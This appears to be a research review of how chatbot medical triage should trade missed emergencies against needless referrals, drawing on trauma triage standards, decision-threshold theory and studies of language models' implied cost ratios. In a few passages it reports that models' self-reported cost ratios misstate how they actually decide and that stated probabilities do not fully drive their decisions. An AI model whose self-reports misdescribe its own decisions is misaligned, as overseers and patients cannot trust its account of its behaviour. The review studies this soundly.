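| Make your own way to an emergency department | 54 | 144 | 39 |
| See a doctor | 7 | 12 | 4 |

With these numbers, a chatbot should send people to hospital by car more readily than by ambulance, if the ambulance adds only cost. It should also accept fewer needless appointments per fracture caught than needless hospital visits per emergency caught. Using one ratio for every level of care would make it too cautious about minor problems or not cautious enough about emergencies.

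The patient loses only time to a false alarm in this example, because the health service pays for the treatment. An uninsured American might also have to pay the whole bill. Prices matter even when someone else pays. At $100,000 per QALY, a loss of 0.36 QALYs is worth $36,000, or only about seven needless trauma centre visits at the $4,833 each that Newgard and colleagues estimated. In England, where a needless trip costs £230, the same loss is worth 47 trips, before subtracting the cost of treatment.

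Some organisations profit from overtriage. Newgard and colleagues warn that trauma centres could struggle financially without the income from patients who don't need them. A chatbot company doesn't pay for an unnecessary hospital visit or, unless someone sues, for a missed emergency, so its finances are a poor guide to the right ratio.

### Should deaths and wasted afternoons share a scale?

Many people will object to this exercise. They might argue that no number of wasted afternoons adds up to a death. The people who waste an afternoon also aren't the people who die, so adding up the two groups' losses hides the fact that some people die to spare others an inconvenience.

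The usual reply is that any fixed level of caution already makes this trade, because a triage service would have to send everybody to miss nobody, and none does. In the six American regions, current practice saves 5.2 more lives a year than the moderate level of caution would, at a first-year cost of about $150,000 per life. The high level would save another 3.7, at about $2.4 million each. The regions therefore act as if a life were worth more than $150,000 and less than $2.4 million, though perhaps nobody ever decided that. Writing the ratio down at least lets other people dispute it.

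This reply convincingly shows that a trade-off is unavoidable, but not that £30,000 per QALY is the right price or that the cost of survivors' health care should count against saving them. Someone could accept that chatbots must miss some emergencies and still give wasted time much less weight than economists do.

The objection also overstates the difference between the two errors. Much undertriage leads only to a few more days of pain, and overtriage can cause deaths if it crowds emergency departments. Even someone who refuses to weigh deaths against inconvenience has to weigh deaths from missed emergencies against deaths from crowding.

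People also make this trade for themselves. Almost everyone with an ordinary headache stays at home, despite a tiny chance of a bleed in the brain. Before asking a chatbot, users don't know whether they will have one of the rare emergencies, so they could reasonably prefer a policy that accepts a few misses. That argument is weaker when false alarms predictably harm some users more than others. A retired person with free health care may not mind a needless trip to hospital, but someone without insurance could lose a day's wages and owe thousands of dollars.

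## Error rates that were argued to be acceptable

A developer could borrow an error rate that experts elsewhere have called acceptable instead of working out a cost ratio. The best known comes from American trauma surgeons, who accept substantial overtriage to keep undertriage below 5%. They set this limit by consensus, few trauma systems have met it, and whether meeting it saves lives is uncertain. Many emergency physicians use a limit of about 1% for missed heart attacks. Telephone triage and chatbots have no limit of similar standing.

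### Where the 5% came from

The American College of Surgeons publishes the standards that its verified trauma centres must meet. Davis, Dirks and colleagues (2017) quote two editions of these standards in *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center*. In the 2006 edition, "it was generally agreed" that overtriage of 25% to 50% was acceptable if it kept undertriage below 5%. The 2014 edition kept the 5% limit but narrowed the acceptable overtriage range to 25% to 35%, on the grounds that "most agree" on it. Davis and colleagues found no study that validated either edition's figures.

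The limits were therefore a professional opinion. Trauma surgeons had reason to care about both errors, because they treat the patients who arrive too late and work in the hospitals that fill up when there is overtriage.

Ambulance crews have a separate national guideline, which an expert panel last revised in 2021. *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues) gives targets of at most 5% undertriage and 35% overtriage, and explains that trauma systems accept more overtriage to avoid deaths. This is a good reason to set the undertriage limit lower, but it doesn't explain why the limit is 5% rather than 3% or 10%.

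The 2011 revision of the crews' guideline also accepted up to four false alarms for each correct one, because it allowed a warning sign onto the checklist if at least 20% of patients with that sign were seriously injured. The 2021 panel dropped this rule because the percentage depends on how common serious injury is among the patients studied. The panel now relies partly on the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a sign occurs in seriously injured patients with how often it occurs in everyone else.

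The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022, revised July 2025) requires trauma centres to audit their overtriage and undertriage rates, but its list of required audits gives no limit for either. A new edition, released in October 2026, takes effect in October 2027.

### One hospital, three undertriage rates

Most trauma studies define a severe injury as an Injury Severity Score of 16 or more. To calculate the score, staff rate the worst injury in each region of the body, square the three highest ratings and add the squares. A single injury rated 4 is enough to reach 16. Staff usually calculate the score after the patient has left hospital, so it can only be used to judge triage decisions afterwards.

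In 2006, the 5% limit applied to severely injured patients whom ambulances took to the wrong hospital. The 2014 edition extended the limit to a trauma centre's decision whether to call its full team to a patient. It also introduced the matrix method, which calculates what fraction of the patients who did not get the full team were severely injured.

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 injured people, 100 of them severely injured. It calls the full team for 90 patients, of whom 60 are severely injured and 30 are not. Its checklist of danger signs applies to 85 patients, and staff call the team for 81 of those.

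| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Undertriage, false-negative rate | 40 of the 100 severely injured | 40% |
| Undertriage, matrix method | 40 of the 910 without the full team | 4.4% |
| Undertriage, checklist method | 4 of the 85 who met the checklist | 4.7% |
| Overtriage, matrix method | 30 of the 90 with the full team | 33% |
| Overtriage, false-positive rate | 30 of the 900 not severely injured | 3.3% |

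This hospital meets both 2014 limits by the matrix method, even though 40% of its severely injured patients did not get the full team. The checklist method, from the Washington State Department of Health's *Undertriage Calculation Methods* (2021), measures whether staff followed their own rules, so a hospital with a bad checklist could still score 0%.

The choice of method matters just as much with real patients. *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* (Dunham, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,076 admissions to a trauma centre in Ohio, where 363 severely injured patients did not get the full team. They made up 64.2% of the severely injured, but the undertriage rate by the matrix method was 21.7%. At the Californian centre that Davis and colleagues studied, the corresponding figures were 55% and 24%. That centre's overtriage rate was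 45% by the matrix method, above the limit of 35%, but only 18% of its patients without severe injuries got the full team.

Dunham and colleagues also pooled seven earlier studies and found average undertriage of 52.2%, ranging from 15.3% to 84.6%. The average is a percentage of severely injured patients, so it can be compared with the Californian 55% but not the 24%.

Changing what counts as a miss can also halve the rate. *A regional trauma system to optimize the pre-hospital triage of trauma patients* covers a network of hospitals in the French Alps. Among patients with a severity grade, undertriage was 17.6% when it included every severely injured patient who went to a smaller hospital. It was 8.5% under the network's own definition, which included only those who later needed a transfer or died there.

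A developer who wants to use the 5% figure should apply it to the false-negative rate, because the matrix rate falls whenever more healthy people use the service. In the first section's invented example, the triage missed 10 of 50 seriously ill people, which gives a false-negative rate of 20% but a matrix rate of only 1.3%.

### Can a trauma system meet both limits?

Ambulance crews rarely come close to the 5%. The guideline by Newgard and colleagues cites a review in which undertriage ranged from 14% to 34% and overtriage from 12% to 31%. For children, undertriage was as high as 51% in one study.

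Crews could miss fewer seriously injured people by following the checklist more strictly, but only with far more overtriage. *Under-Triage and Over-Triage Using the Field Triage Guidelines for Injured Patients* (2022) compares crews' actual decisions with the 2011 checklist for one group of patients. Crews undertriaged 33.8% of the seriously injured and overtriaged 12.2% of the others. If they had followed the checklist exactly, they would have undertriaged 8.9% and overtriaged 64.2%. Overtriage would have been almost twice the limit, and undertriage would still have been too high.

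The measure d′, which separates discrimination from caution, helps to explain the difficulty. Keeping undertriage to 5% and overtriage to 35% requires a d′ of about 2.0. The crews' results give about 1.6. Strict use of the checklist gives only about 1.0, so crews' own judgement presumably adds something. If crews kept their d′ of 1.6 and became cautious enough to catch 95% of serious injuries, they would needlessly send about half of the patients without serious injuries to a trauma centre.

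The symptom checkers of 2015 and 2020 had a pooled d′ of about 1.5 or 1.6 on written cases. A chatbot with a similar d′ could not meet both trauma limits at any level of caution. To meet them, it would have to become better at telling emergencies from other cases.

Such improvement is possible but may be slow. In the Dutch study *Accuracy of Prehospital Triage of Adult Patients With Traumatic Injuries*, undertriage fell from 31.8% to 26.8% after a programme to improve triage, while overtriage stayed at about 20%. The crews became more accurate without becoming more cautious, but their undertriage rate was still more than five times the limit.

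Hospitals would also need room for the extra patients. Davis and colleagues cite an estimate from Pennsylvania that trauma centres would need five times their capacity to meet the 5% limit.

### Does missing the target cost lives?

Davis and colleagues argue that most of the patients whom the matrix method labels as undertriaged did not need the full team. Of the 7,031 patients at their centre, 2,282 were severely injured. The full team includes a senior trauma surgeon and has to be ready when the patient arrives, or within 15 minutes if there was no warning. The lesser responses bring more junior surgeons within 30 minutes. Davis and colleagues give these results for the severely injured:

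| Response | Patients | Median consciousness score (3 to 15) | Had abdominal surgery | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 1,026 | 6 | 24% | 32% |
| Limited team | 378 | 15 | 9% | 7% |
| Consultation | 878 | 15 | 3% | 3% |

Only three of the 58 abdominal operations in the two lower groups had a delay that the researchers considered unjustified, and one of those three was one minute late.

The overtriage label was also misleading, because it included patients who clearly needed the full team. Of the 848 patients labeled as not needing it, 112 died. Almost all of these 112 were dead or dying when they arrived, and staff could not complete the tests that would have revealed their injuries, so their scores were probably too low.

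These results are good evidence that the injury score is a poor reference standard, but they don't show that undertriage was harmless. Patients treated by the full team died more often because staff had correctly picked out the sickest. Some of the 57 undertriaged patients who died might have lived if a senior surgeon had been waiting for them. The hospital also recorded only the highest level of response each patient received, so a patient counts as correctly triaged even if staff first underestimated the case and upgraded it later.

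Defenders of the target can reply that the right hospital saves lives. Newgard and colleagues cite a study in which seriously injured adults were 25% less likely to die within a year if they went to a top-level trauma centre, though the benefit for older people is less clear. In *Right patient to the right place*, which matched patients on characteristics such as injury severity, 20% of the undertriaged patients died in hospital, compared with 13% of the others. For children who needed specialised care, *Effect of under triage on early mortality after major pediatric trauma* estimates from a matched analysis that undertriage raised the risk of dying within a day by about 3 percentage points. Only 19 of the 1,143 children in that study died within a day, so a few more or fewer deaths could have changed the result considerably.

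Most of this evidence concerns patients who went to the wrong hospital, but the patients in California were already in a trauma centre. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly tells to stay at home is more like a patient at the wrong hospital, and probably worse off.

Evidence of harm also comes from inside trauma centres. *Noncompliance with American College of Surgeons Committee on Trauma recommended criteria*, by Tignanelli, Vander Kolk and colleagues, covers 51,792 patients at 29 centres in Michigan. The College lists danger signs for which the full trauma team should always be called. The researchers could check four of these, including very low blood pressure and a gunshot wound to the trunk. Only 66% of patients with at least one of the four got the full team.

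Among patients with a danger sign, 30% of those who were undertriaged died, compared with 21% of the rest. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because all the undertriaged patients had severe injuries and many of the others did not. A better argument for the defenders is that centres that more often followed the criteria had about 20% lower odds of death, after adjustment for patients' injuries and other characteristics.

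The Californian and Michigan results can be reconciled by looking at which undertriaged patients had danger signs. Staff in California followed their criteria for 99% of patients, so the people they undertriaged mostly had no danger sign. Staff in Michigan often ignored danger signs. Of the 6,300 patients there who counted as undertriaged, 728 had one of the four signs, and 30% of them died, compared with 4% of the 5,572 who had none.

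The 5% limit counts both groups of misses equally. Tignanelli and colleagues estimated that following the criteria every time would have corrected the 728 misses and called the full team needlessly for another 1,311 patients, fewer than two for each miss corrected. Catching the other 5,572 would probably have required far more overtriage per patient, because no obvious sign distinguished them.

For the same reason, a chatbot could have two limits on its error rate. A very strict limit would cover people who report a recognised danger sign, such as sudden weakness on one side of the body, and a looser one would cover emergencies that are hard to recognise from a description. The strict limit should also cover people who would have reported a danger sign if the chatbot had asked. Otherwise, the chatbot could meet the limit by asking fewer questions.

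Even an unrealistic target can be useful if it makes hospitals look at their mistakes. Davis and colleagues want hospitals to review the care itself instead, but they concede that the College's goals might never have been evaluated without the matrix method.

### One per cent for heart attacks

Emergency physicians face a similar choice when someone with chest pain seems well enough to go home. Than and colleagues' 2013 survey of emergency physicians is the usual source for the idea that they should miss no more than 1% of heart attacks and other major cardiac events in the following weeks. A survey is better evidence than a statement that doctors generally agree, because it shows how many hold the view. But it still records opinion, and doctors who fear a lawsuit may want a lower limit than their patients would choose.

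Others have argued that 1% is too strict. A 2018 policy from the American College of Emergency Physicians allows 1% to 2%. Further tests on people at very low risk produce false alarms, which lead to some unnecessary invasive procedures. Below some level of risk, testing everybody may do more harm than missing a few heart attacks.

The denominator causes confusion here too. Suppose that 1,000 people come in with chest pain, 100 of them have a serious heart problem, and doctors send 600 people home. Doctors may miss six of the serious problems if the limit is 1% of the people sent home, but only one if it is 1% of the serious problems. Missing six would be 6% of the serious problems, so the first limit is slightly looser than the trauma surgeons' 5%.

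Both readings assume that a heart tracing and blood tests are available. A chatbot has neither, so it could probably stay under 1% only by sending most people with chest pain to hospital. That may be the right policy for chest pain, but applying the same limit to every symptom would make the chatbot refer almost everyone.

### Telephone lines, symptom checkers and chatbots

Telephone triage has no equally well-known limit on undertriage. National targets for England's NHS 111 have mainly covered things like how quickly staff answer and how many callers speak to a clinician. The Wiltshire trial of nurse triage set a limit in advance on deaths (no more than 25% above the usual number), but not on wrong advice.

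For symptom checkers, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet recommend an acceptable error rate. Studies define errors differently, use different methods to find them, and sometimes don't separate undertriage from overtriage. The researchers recommend that companies aim for the lower end of the error rates found in telephone triage by primary care services, which they summarise as 10% to 19% for undertriage and 13% to 19% for overtriage. They also think remote triage should lean towards caution, because the software can't examine anyone.

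Two of the four researchers worked for Your.MD, which made a symptom checker, and one for eConsult, which sells online consultations. A standard based on existing services would suit such companies better than a limit of 5% or 1%. However, the researchers say companies should publish their error rates and limitations, and they give sound reasons for not naming an acceptable rate.

A more serious weakness of their recommendation is that most of the telephone rates are shares of all callers. In the invented group of 1,000 users, 50 need urgent care. A program that told everybody to stay at home would miss all 50, but it would undertriage only 5% of users if we count only missed urgent cases. That is half the 10% found at the better telephone services. Matching those services is a sensible aim only if the chatbot's users are about as ill as the callers, or if urgent cases are compared separately.

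The recommendation is also based on how well services perform now, not how well they should perform. If nurses undertriage 10% of callers because they have too little time for each call, the same rate is harder to justify for a chatbot without that time pressure.

Numerical limits on errors in chatbot triage are hard to find, even in regulators' and researchers' publications from 2025 and 2026. Researchers have reported many chatbot error rates, but a rate is a limit only if someone argues that it is acceptable.

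Most existing services could not meet a 5% limit on missed emergencies. The miss rates already given for NHS 111's clinicians, Californian emergency nurses, the symptom checkers of 2020 and ChatGPT Health are based on different definitions of an emergency, but all are more than three times that limit.

A chatbot should arguably meet a stricter standard than a hospital nurse, because nobody is watching the people it reassures. But a chatbot that missed 10% of emergencies would fail the 5% limit and still do much better than people judging written cases without help, who miss about a third. If its developers made it refuse to answer until it could meet the limit, some of its users would be in more danger.

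## Setting the threshold for sending someone to care

If a developer judges that missing an emergency is R times as bad as a needless referral, the chatbot should advise emergency care whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1/(1 + R). If R is 20, the threshold is about 5%. Getting a chatbot to apply the threshold is harder than calculating it. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, found that capable models usually adjust their advice in the direction a stated ratio implies, but some adjust it too little, and most give inaccurate probabilities.

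### From a cost ratio to a probability

Pauker and Kassirer derived the formula in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues explain the reasoning in *The threshold model revisited* (2018). The benefit, B, is how much better a patient with the disease does if treated than if untreated. The harm, H, is how much worse treatment makes the outcome for a patient who doesn't have the disease.

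In triage, the "treatment" is sending someone to the emergency department. If p is the probability that the person has an emergency, B is the benefit of sending someone who has one, and H is the harm of sending someone who doesn't, then the expected benefit is pB and the expected harm is (1 − p)H. The expected benefit is larger when p is above H/(B + H). The cost ratio R is B/H, so this threshold equals 1/(1 + R).

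| Cost ratio | Refer if the probability is above | People sent for each emergency, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 6 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 21 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 101 |

The last column can be used to choose a ratio without putting a price on anything. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor has a threshold of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

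The user with chest pain and sweating in an earlier example had a 7.5% probability of a heart attack. A chatbot with a ratio of 20 would send this user to hospital, and one with a ratio of 10 would not.

B is the benefit of prompt care, which can be much smaller than the illness's total harm. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes a side effect as bad as a heart attack in 1% of people who take it. The drug is worth taking only if the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. Similarly, the less a hospital can do about an illness, the higher the threshold for sending someone there should be.

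People also differ in how much they mind a needless trip. If one user minds it twice as much as another, the ratio halves, say from 20 to 10, and the threshold nearly doubles. A chatbot could ask users about this, but some would mind the trip because they can't afford it. Raising the threshold for them would miss more emergencies among poorer people, so a developer might reasonably keep one threshold and tell users about cheaper places to get care.

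### Two thresholds for three options

The formula covers a choice between two options, but most triage scales have more. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of AI triage for Nigerian primary care, has three: refer now, refer today or treat here. It scores models with a table of penalties for each combination of advice and need. In a version for places with plenty of hospital capacity, the penalty for treating an emergency locally is 50 points. In a version for places where hospitals are nearly full, the penalty for immediately referring someone who needed only local treatment is 8 points.

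With such a table, the best advice is the option with the lowest expected loss. As an invented example, suppose that a needless emergency visit has a loss of 1 and a needless appointment has a loss of 0.25. Telling someone with an emergency to stay at home has a loss of 25, and telling them to see a doctor within two days has a loss of 10. If the only options are home and the emergency department, the chatbot should recommend the emergency department when the probability of an emergency is above 1/26, or 3.8%. If an appointment is also possible, it should recommend home below 1.6%, an appointment between 1.6% and 7.0%, and the emergency department above 7.0%.

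Adding a middle option therefore reduces emergency referrals. Someone with a 5% chance of an emergency would go to hospital under the first scheme but wait for a doctor under the second, although the facts and the consequences of each choice are the same.

### More caution or better judgement

Each threshold produces one sensitivity and one false-positive rate. If a chatbot estimates every user's probability of having an emergency, and its developer gradually lowers the threshold from 100%, the chatbot sends nobody to care at first, then more and more people. Each extra person sent raises the sensitivity if they have an emergency and the false-positive rate if they don't. Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which ends where the chatbot sends everybody.

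Changing the threshold only moves the chatbot along this curve. To catch more emergencies at the same false-positive rate, the chatbot needs a better curve, which might come from a stronger model or from asking the user for a missing fact. The area under the curve measures how good the curve is. It is the chance that the chatbot gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

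Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on the base rate of emergencies as well as a system's point on the curve. Suppose 100,000 people use one of two systems, and 2% of them have emergencies.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 85% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 10% |
| Emergencies missed | 100 | 300 |
| Needless referrals | 29,400 | 9,800 |

System A misses 200 fewer emergencies but sends 19,600 more people to care needlessly, or 98 for each miss it avoids. System A is better only if one miss is worse than 98 needless referrals. The two systems are about equally good at telling emergencies from other cases (a d′ of about 2.2 for A and 2.3 for B), so the main difference is that A is more cautious.

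If 20% of the users had emergencies, A would miss 1,000 and send 24,000 people needlessly, while B would miss 3,000 and send 8,000. A would make only eight more needless referrals than B for each additional emergency it caught. At 9%, the share of severely injured patients in the English ambulance model, it would make about 20.

System A meets both of the American trauma limits, at most 5% undertriage and 35% overtriage, while system B exceeds the undertriage limit. A trauma service with a 20% base rate could choose A even if it considered a miss only ten times as bad as a needless referral. A chatbot developer who chose A because it meets the same limits, with the same error rates, would be implying that a miss is at least 98 times as bad.

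### Comparing systems by net benefit

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced net benefit, which combines both errors into one number. It equals the sensitivity times the base rate, minus 1/R times the false-positive rate times the share of people without an emergency. For a fixed group of users, this amounts to counting the emergencies caught and subtracting one for every R needless referrals. The table uses R = 20 and gives the result for 100,000 users.

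| Policy | Emergencies caught (2% base rate) | Needless referrals (2% base rate) | Net benefit at 2% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1,900 | 29,400 | 430 | 17,800 |
| System B | 1,700 | 9,800 | 1,210 | 16,600 |
| Refer everyone | 2,000 | 98,000 | −2,900 | 16,000 |
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a 2% base rate, system B is as good as a system that catches 1,210 emergencies without any false alarms. Referring everyone catches all 2,000 emergencies, but the needless referrals do more harm than catching those emergencies does good. At a 20% base rate, system A is best, and referring everyone is almost as good as using B.

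A developer doesn't need to know the exact ratio to use this method. Vickers and colleagues suggest comparing policies across the whole range of reasonable thresholds. At a 2% base rate, these are the best choices:

| Cost ratio | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below about 6 | Refer nobody |
| About 6 to 98 | System B |
| 98 to 686 | System A |
| Above 686 | Refer everyone |

People who disagree about whether the ratio should be 10 or 50 can therefore still agree on system B. The case for referring everyone is even weaker than it appears in the table, because net benefit does not account for crowding.

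### The cost ratios that models use by default

A chatbot that gives triage advice acts as if it had a cost ratio, even if nobody has chosen one. Yamin and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, worked out this ratio for six models: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash. They ran each model at three levels of reasoning, for a total of 18 configurations.

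The researchers used the cases from the ChatGPT Health study. For each case, they asked a model for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the patient needed emergency care now. In a separate conversation, they asked it whether the patient should go to the emergency room now, and it could answer only yes or no. Keeping the questions apart prevented the model from adjusting its probability to fit its decision.

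The researchers then looked for the probability at which each configuration switched from mostly "no" to mostly "yes". Suppose a model refers nearly everyone it gives a probability above 20%, and hardly anyone below that. A threshold of 20% corresponds to a cost ratio of 4, so the model behaves as if a missed emergency were four times as bad as a needless visit. Real answers don't switch so sharply, so the researchers fitted a statistical curve and set the threshold where the model was as likely to refer as not. This rule generally matched between 80% and 100% of a configuration's decisions.

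Without instructions on how to weigh misses against needless referrals, the configurations all treated misses as worse, but by very different amounts that also changed with the level of reasoning. A developer who switches to a newer model, or turns down the reasoning to save money, could therefore change how cautious the chatbot is without meaning to.

The main analysis covered 576 variants of the cases, 64 of them emergencies. It excluded variants for which the physicians had accepted either the emergency department or a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours as a correct answer. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, all with high reasoning, caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and needlessly sent 12% to 28% of the other patients. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and needlessly sent about 10% of the others.

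All the models ranked the cases well, with an area under the curve between 0.95 and 0.99 at high reasoning. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models differed mostly in their implied cost ratios, not in their ability to recognise emergencies.

The ranking was less impressive in a second analysis of all 1,248 variants, which counted the borderline cases as emergencies. The area was then between 0.88 and 0.94. If the probabilities follow bell curves of equal width, an area of 0.95 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.3, like system B's, and an area of 0.88 to about 1.7. The second figure is only a little above the 1.5 or 1.6 of the symptom checkers, though those faced different cases. In the second analysis, ChatGPT Health caught 42% of the emergencies and sent 8% of the others. (The paper attributes these figures to GPT-5-mini, but they fit ChatGPT Health's published answers.)

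### How far a stated ratio moved each model

Yamin and colleagues next told the models how bad each error was, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and calculated the ratio that the models' new decisions implied.

| Model | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Followed it closely, even with minimal reasoning |
| GPT-5-mini | Followed it closely with reasoning, but hardly moved without |
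| DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash | Followed it closely with reasoning, but hardly moved without |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction at every level of reasoning, but too little |

The Claude models fell furthest short at the extremes, such as when a miss was supposed to be 100 times as bad as a needless visit. A developer could compensate by stating a more extreme ratio than intended, but would have to measure the effect first. The configurations that hardly changed stayed cautious regardless of the prompt, so the instruction failed mainly when it was meant to reduce caution.

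The prompt Yamin and colleagues published reads more like an exercise in decision theory than like ordinary language, which is how they describe these instructions. They assigned a cost of 10 to a missed emergency and 1 to an unnecessary visit, told the model that it had training in decision analysis, and asked for the decision with the lowest expected cost. Stating the threshold directly, as a probability of 0.09, worked about as well. The results don't show whether a vaguer instruction, such as "err on the side of caution", would shift a model's threshold by a predictable amount.

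An earlier experiment was less encouraging. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four diagnostic tasks to DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5, and let the models decline to decide. Telling the models how bad each outcome would be usually moved their decisions in the right direction, but many of the changes were too small or too large, and a minority went in the wrong direction. The newer triage models may be better at this, or a yes-or-no question may be easier.

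The same experiment shows that a developer can't find out a chatbot's cost ratio by asking it. The ratios that the models reported tended to exaggerate how heavily their decisions weighted a miss, and matched only 24% to 60% of those decisions. The ratios that the researchers worked out from the decisions matched 61% to 82%.

### Finding a threshold when the probabilities are wrong

The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when the chatbot gives people a 5% probability of an emergency, about 5% of them have one. A model can rank people perfectly without being calibrated. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's probabilities by ten. The ranking, and so the area under the curve, would stay the same, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that it was 4% and might decline a biopsy.

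Most of the models that Yamin and colleagues tested were poorly calibrated, so applying the 4.8% threshold to their answers could make a chatbot far too cautious or not cautious enough. The researchers suggest choosing the threshold from cases that clinicians have reviewed:

1. Choose a cost ratio, such as 5.
2. Ask the model for the probability of an emergency in each reviewed case.
3. Try every possible threshold, counting each miss as 5 and each needless referral as 1.
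4. Keep the threshold with the lowest total.

If a model's probabilities are too high, the resulting threshold might be 50% instead of the formula's 16.7%. The developer can then state the equivalent ratio in the prompt, which here is 1 instead of the intended 5. Alternatively, ordinary software can compare the model's probability with the threshold, which removes the risk that the model fails to follow the instruction. Neither method corrects the probabilities, and both work only while the model's errors stay much the same, so Yamin and colleagues recommend updating the threshold periodically.

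The best threshold also depends on the share of emergencies among the reviewed cases. In the main case set, 11% of the variants were emergencies. If the model scores cases the same way elsewhere, the threshold that is best for a ratio of 5 on those cases would be best for a ratio of about 31 among users with a 2% base rate of emergencies, by the same arithmetic as in the comparison of systems A and B. A developer who wanted a ratio of 5 would therefore get a chatbot about six times as cautious as intended. Counting each non-emergency in the case set about six times would correct this.

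Reviewing real conversations would give the right mix of cases, but few emergencies. At a 2% base rate, 1,000 conversations would include about 20 emergencies, so missing one more would change the measured sensitivity by five percentage points. The modest sample of local cases that Yamin and colleagues have in mind may be enough for a hospital, where emergencies are common, but it would be too small for most chatbots.

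### Two illnesses and an uncertain probability

The excellent ranking in the main analysis and ChatGPT Health's 52% miss rate are both based on the same two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. The 64 emergencies are variants of only four texts, and a peer reviewer of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper objected that such variants hardly test a model if they don't affect its answers.

Leaving out the borderline cases also made the ranking easier, because the models had to rank two acute illnesses above cases like a sore throat, a growing mole and mildly abnormal liver tests. The second analysis is more varied, with 20 emergency scenarios, but in 14 of them the physicians would also have accepted seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. An area of 0.95 or more therefore doesn't show that these models would recognise most emergencies among real users.

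A second problem is that a model's stated probability may not be what determines its decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using the same four diagnostic tasks and models. They predicted each patient's true condition from the model's stated probability, then checked whether adding the model's decision improved the prediction. It should not have done so if the probability reflected all the information the model had used.

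The decision contained extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the effect was usually small for the stronger models. Knowing the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama. So the recovered cost ratio usefully summarizes how a model behaves, but the model doesn't necessarily use it.

A developer can make a model's decisions follow its probability estimates more consistently by including those estimates in the prompt. When researchers gave GPT-5 its own earlier probability, the high-reasoning version followed a single rule in 100% of cases, up from 75%. But this also changed the cost ratios implied by the models' decisions, so a developer would need to measure the ratio again.

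The third problem is that ChatGPT Health missed some emergencies for reasons other than its threshold, so a different threshold could not have fixed those misses. Its underlying model was apparently GPT-5-mini, which, with medium or high reasoning, agreed with ChatGPT Health's published decisions more often than any other model tested. If ChatGPT Health had merely used too high a threshold, its results should lie on GPT-5-mini's curve. They lie below it because ChatGPT Health missed more emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities predict at the same false-positive rate.

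Yamin and colleagues suggest that the product may not have applied a consistent cost ratio. They couldn't test this, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues studied is no longer available and OpenAI has not published its instructions.

### Was it the threshold or the answer format?

Yamin and colleagues explain much of ChatGPT Health's undertriage by an implicit tendency to avoid sending people to hospital needlessly. Fraile Navarro and colleagues explain much of the measured failure by the format of the answer. Both explanations imply that the model largely recognised how urgent the cases were but went wrong in turning that into advice. A developer needs to know which explanation applies, because the first calls for new instructions to the chatbot and the second for better scoring of the test.

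The main evidence for the threshold comes from Yamin and colleagues, who report that when the prompt gave GPT-5-mini a cost ratio of 5 or 10, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, without an increase in needless referrals. (It is unclear whether they mean percentage points.) A lower threshold usually adds some false alarms. There may have been no increase here because the few emergency vignettes all happened to lie just below the old threshold, or because the instruction made the model apply its own probabilities more consistently, which would improve its judgement as well as its caution.

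It is also doubtful that ChatGPT Health gave too little weight to missed emergencies. Nobody could ask it for probabilities, so its cost ratio is unknown, but GPT-5-mini's default ratios favoured avoiding misses. A model with such a ratio can still miss emergencies if its probabilities are too low. With a ratio of 4, for example, it would refer anyone whose risk it put above 20%, but it would miss the asthma patient if it estimated their risk at 15%. OpenAI's instructions for ChatGPT Health could also have made it less cautious than the underlying model.

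The best evidence that answer format affects the decision is an experiment in which Gemini 3.1 Pro sent an asthma patient to emergency care in all 25 prose answers but none of the 25 letter answers. The prompts included nothing about costs, so a fixed threshold can't explain the change.

The answer format could, however, have changed the threshold. Yamin and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question, whereas ChatGPT Health had to choose among four levels, and whenever it missed an emergency, it chose the level just below the emergency department. As in the invented example with three options, a middle option can raise the threshold for emergency care even if the consequences of each error stay the same. Part of the gap between ChatGPT Health's 48% and the newer models' 94% to 100% may come from the number of options.

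The format can't explain everything either, because six other models given the same format sent the asthma patient with test results to the emergency department, while ChatGPT Health usually didn't.

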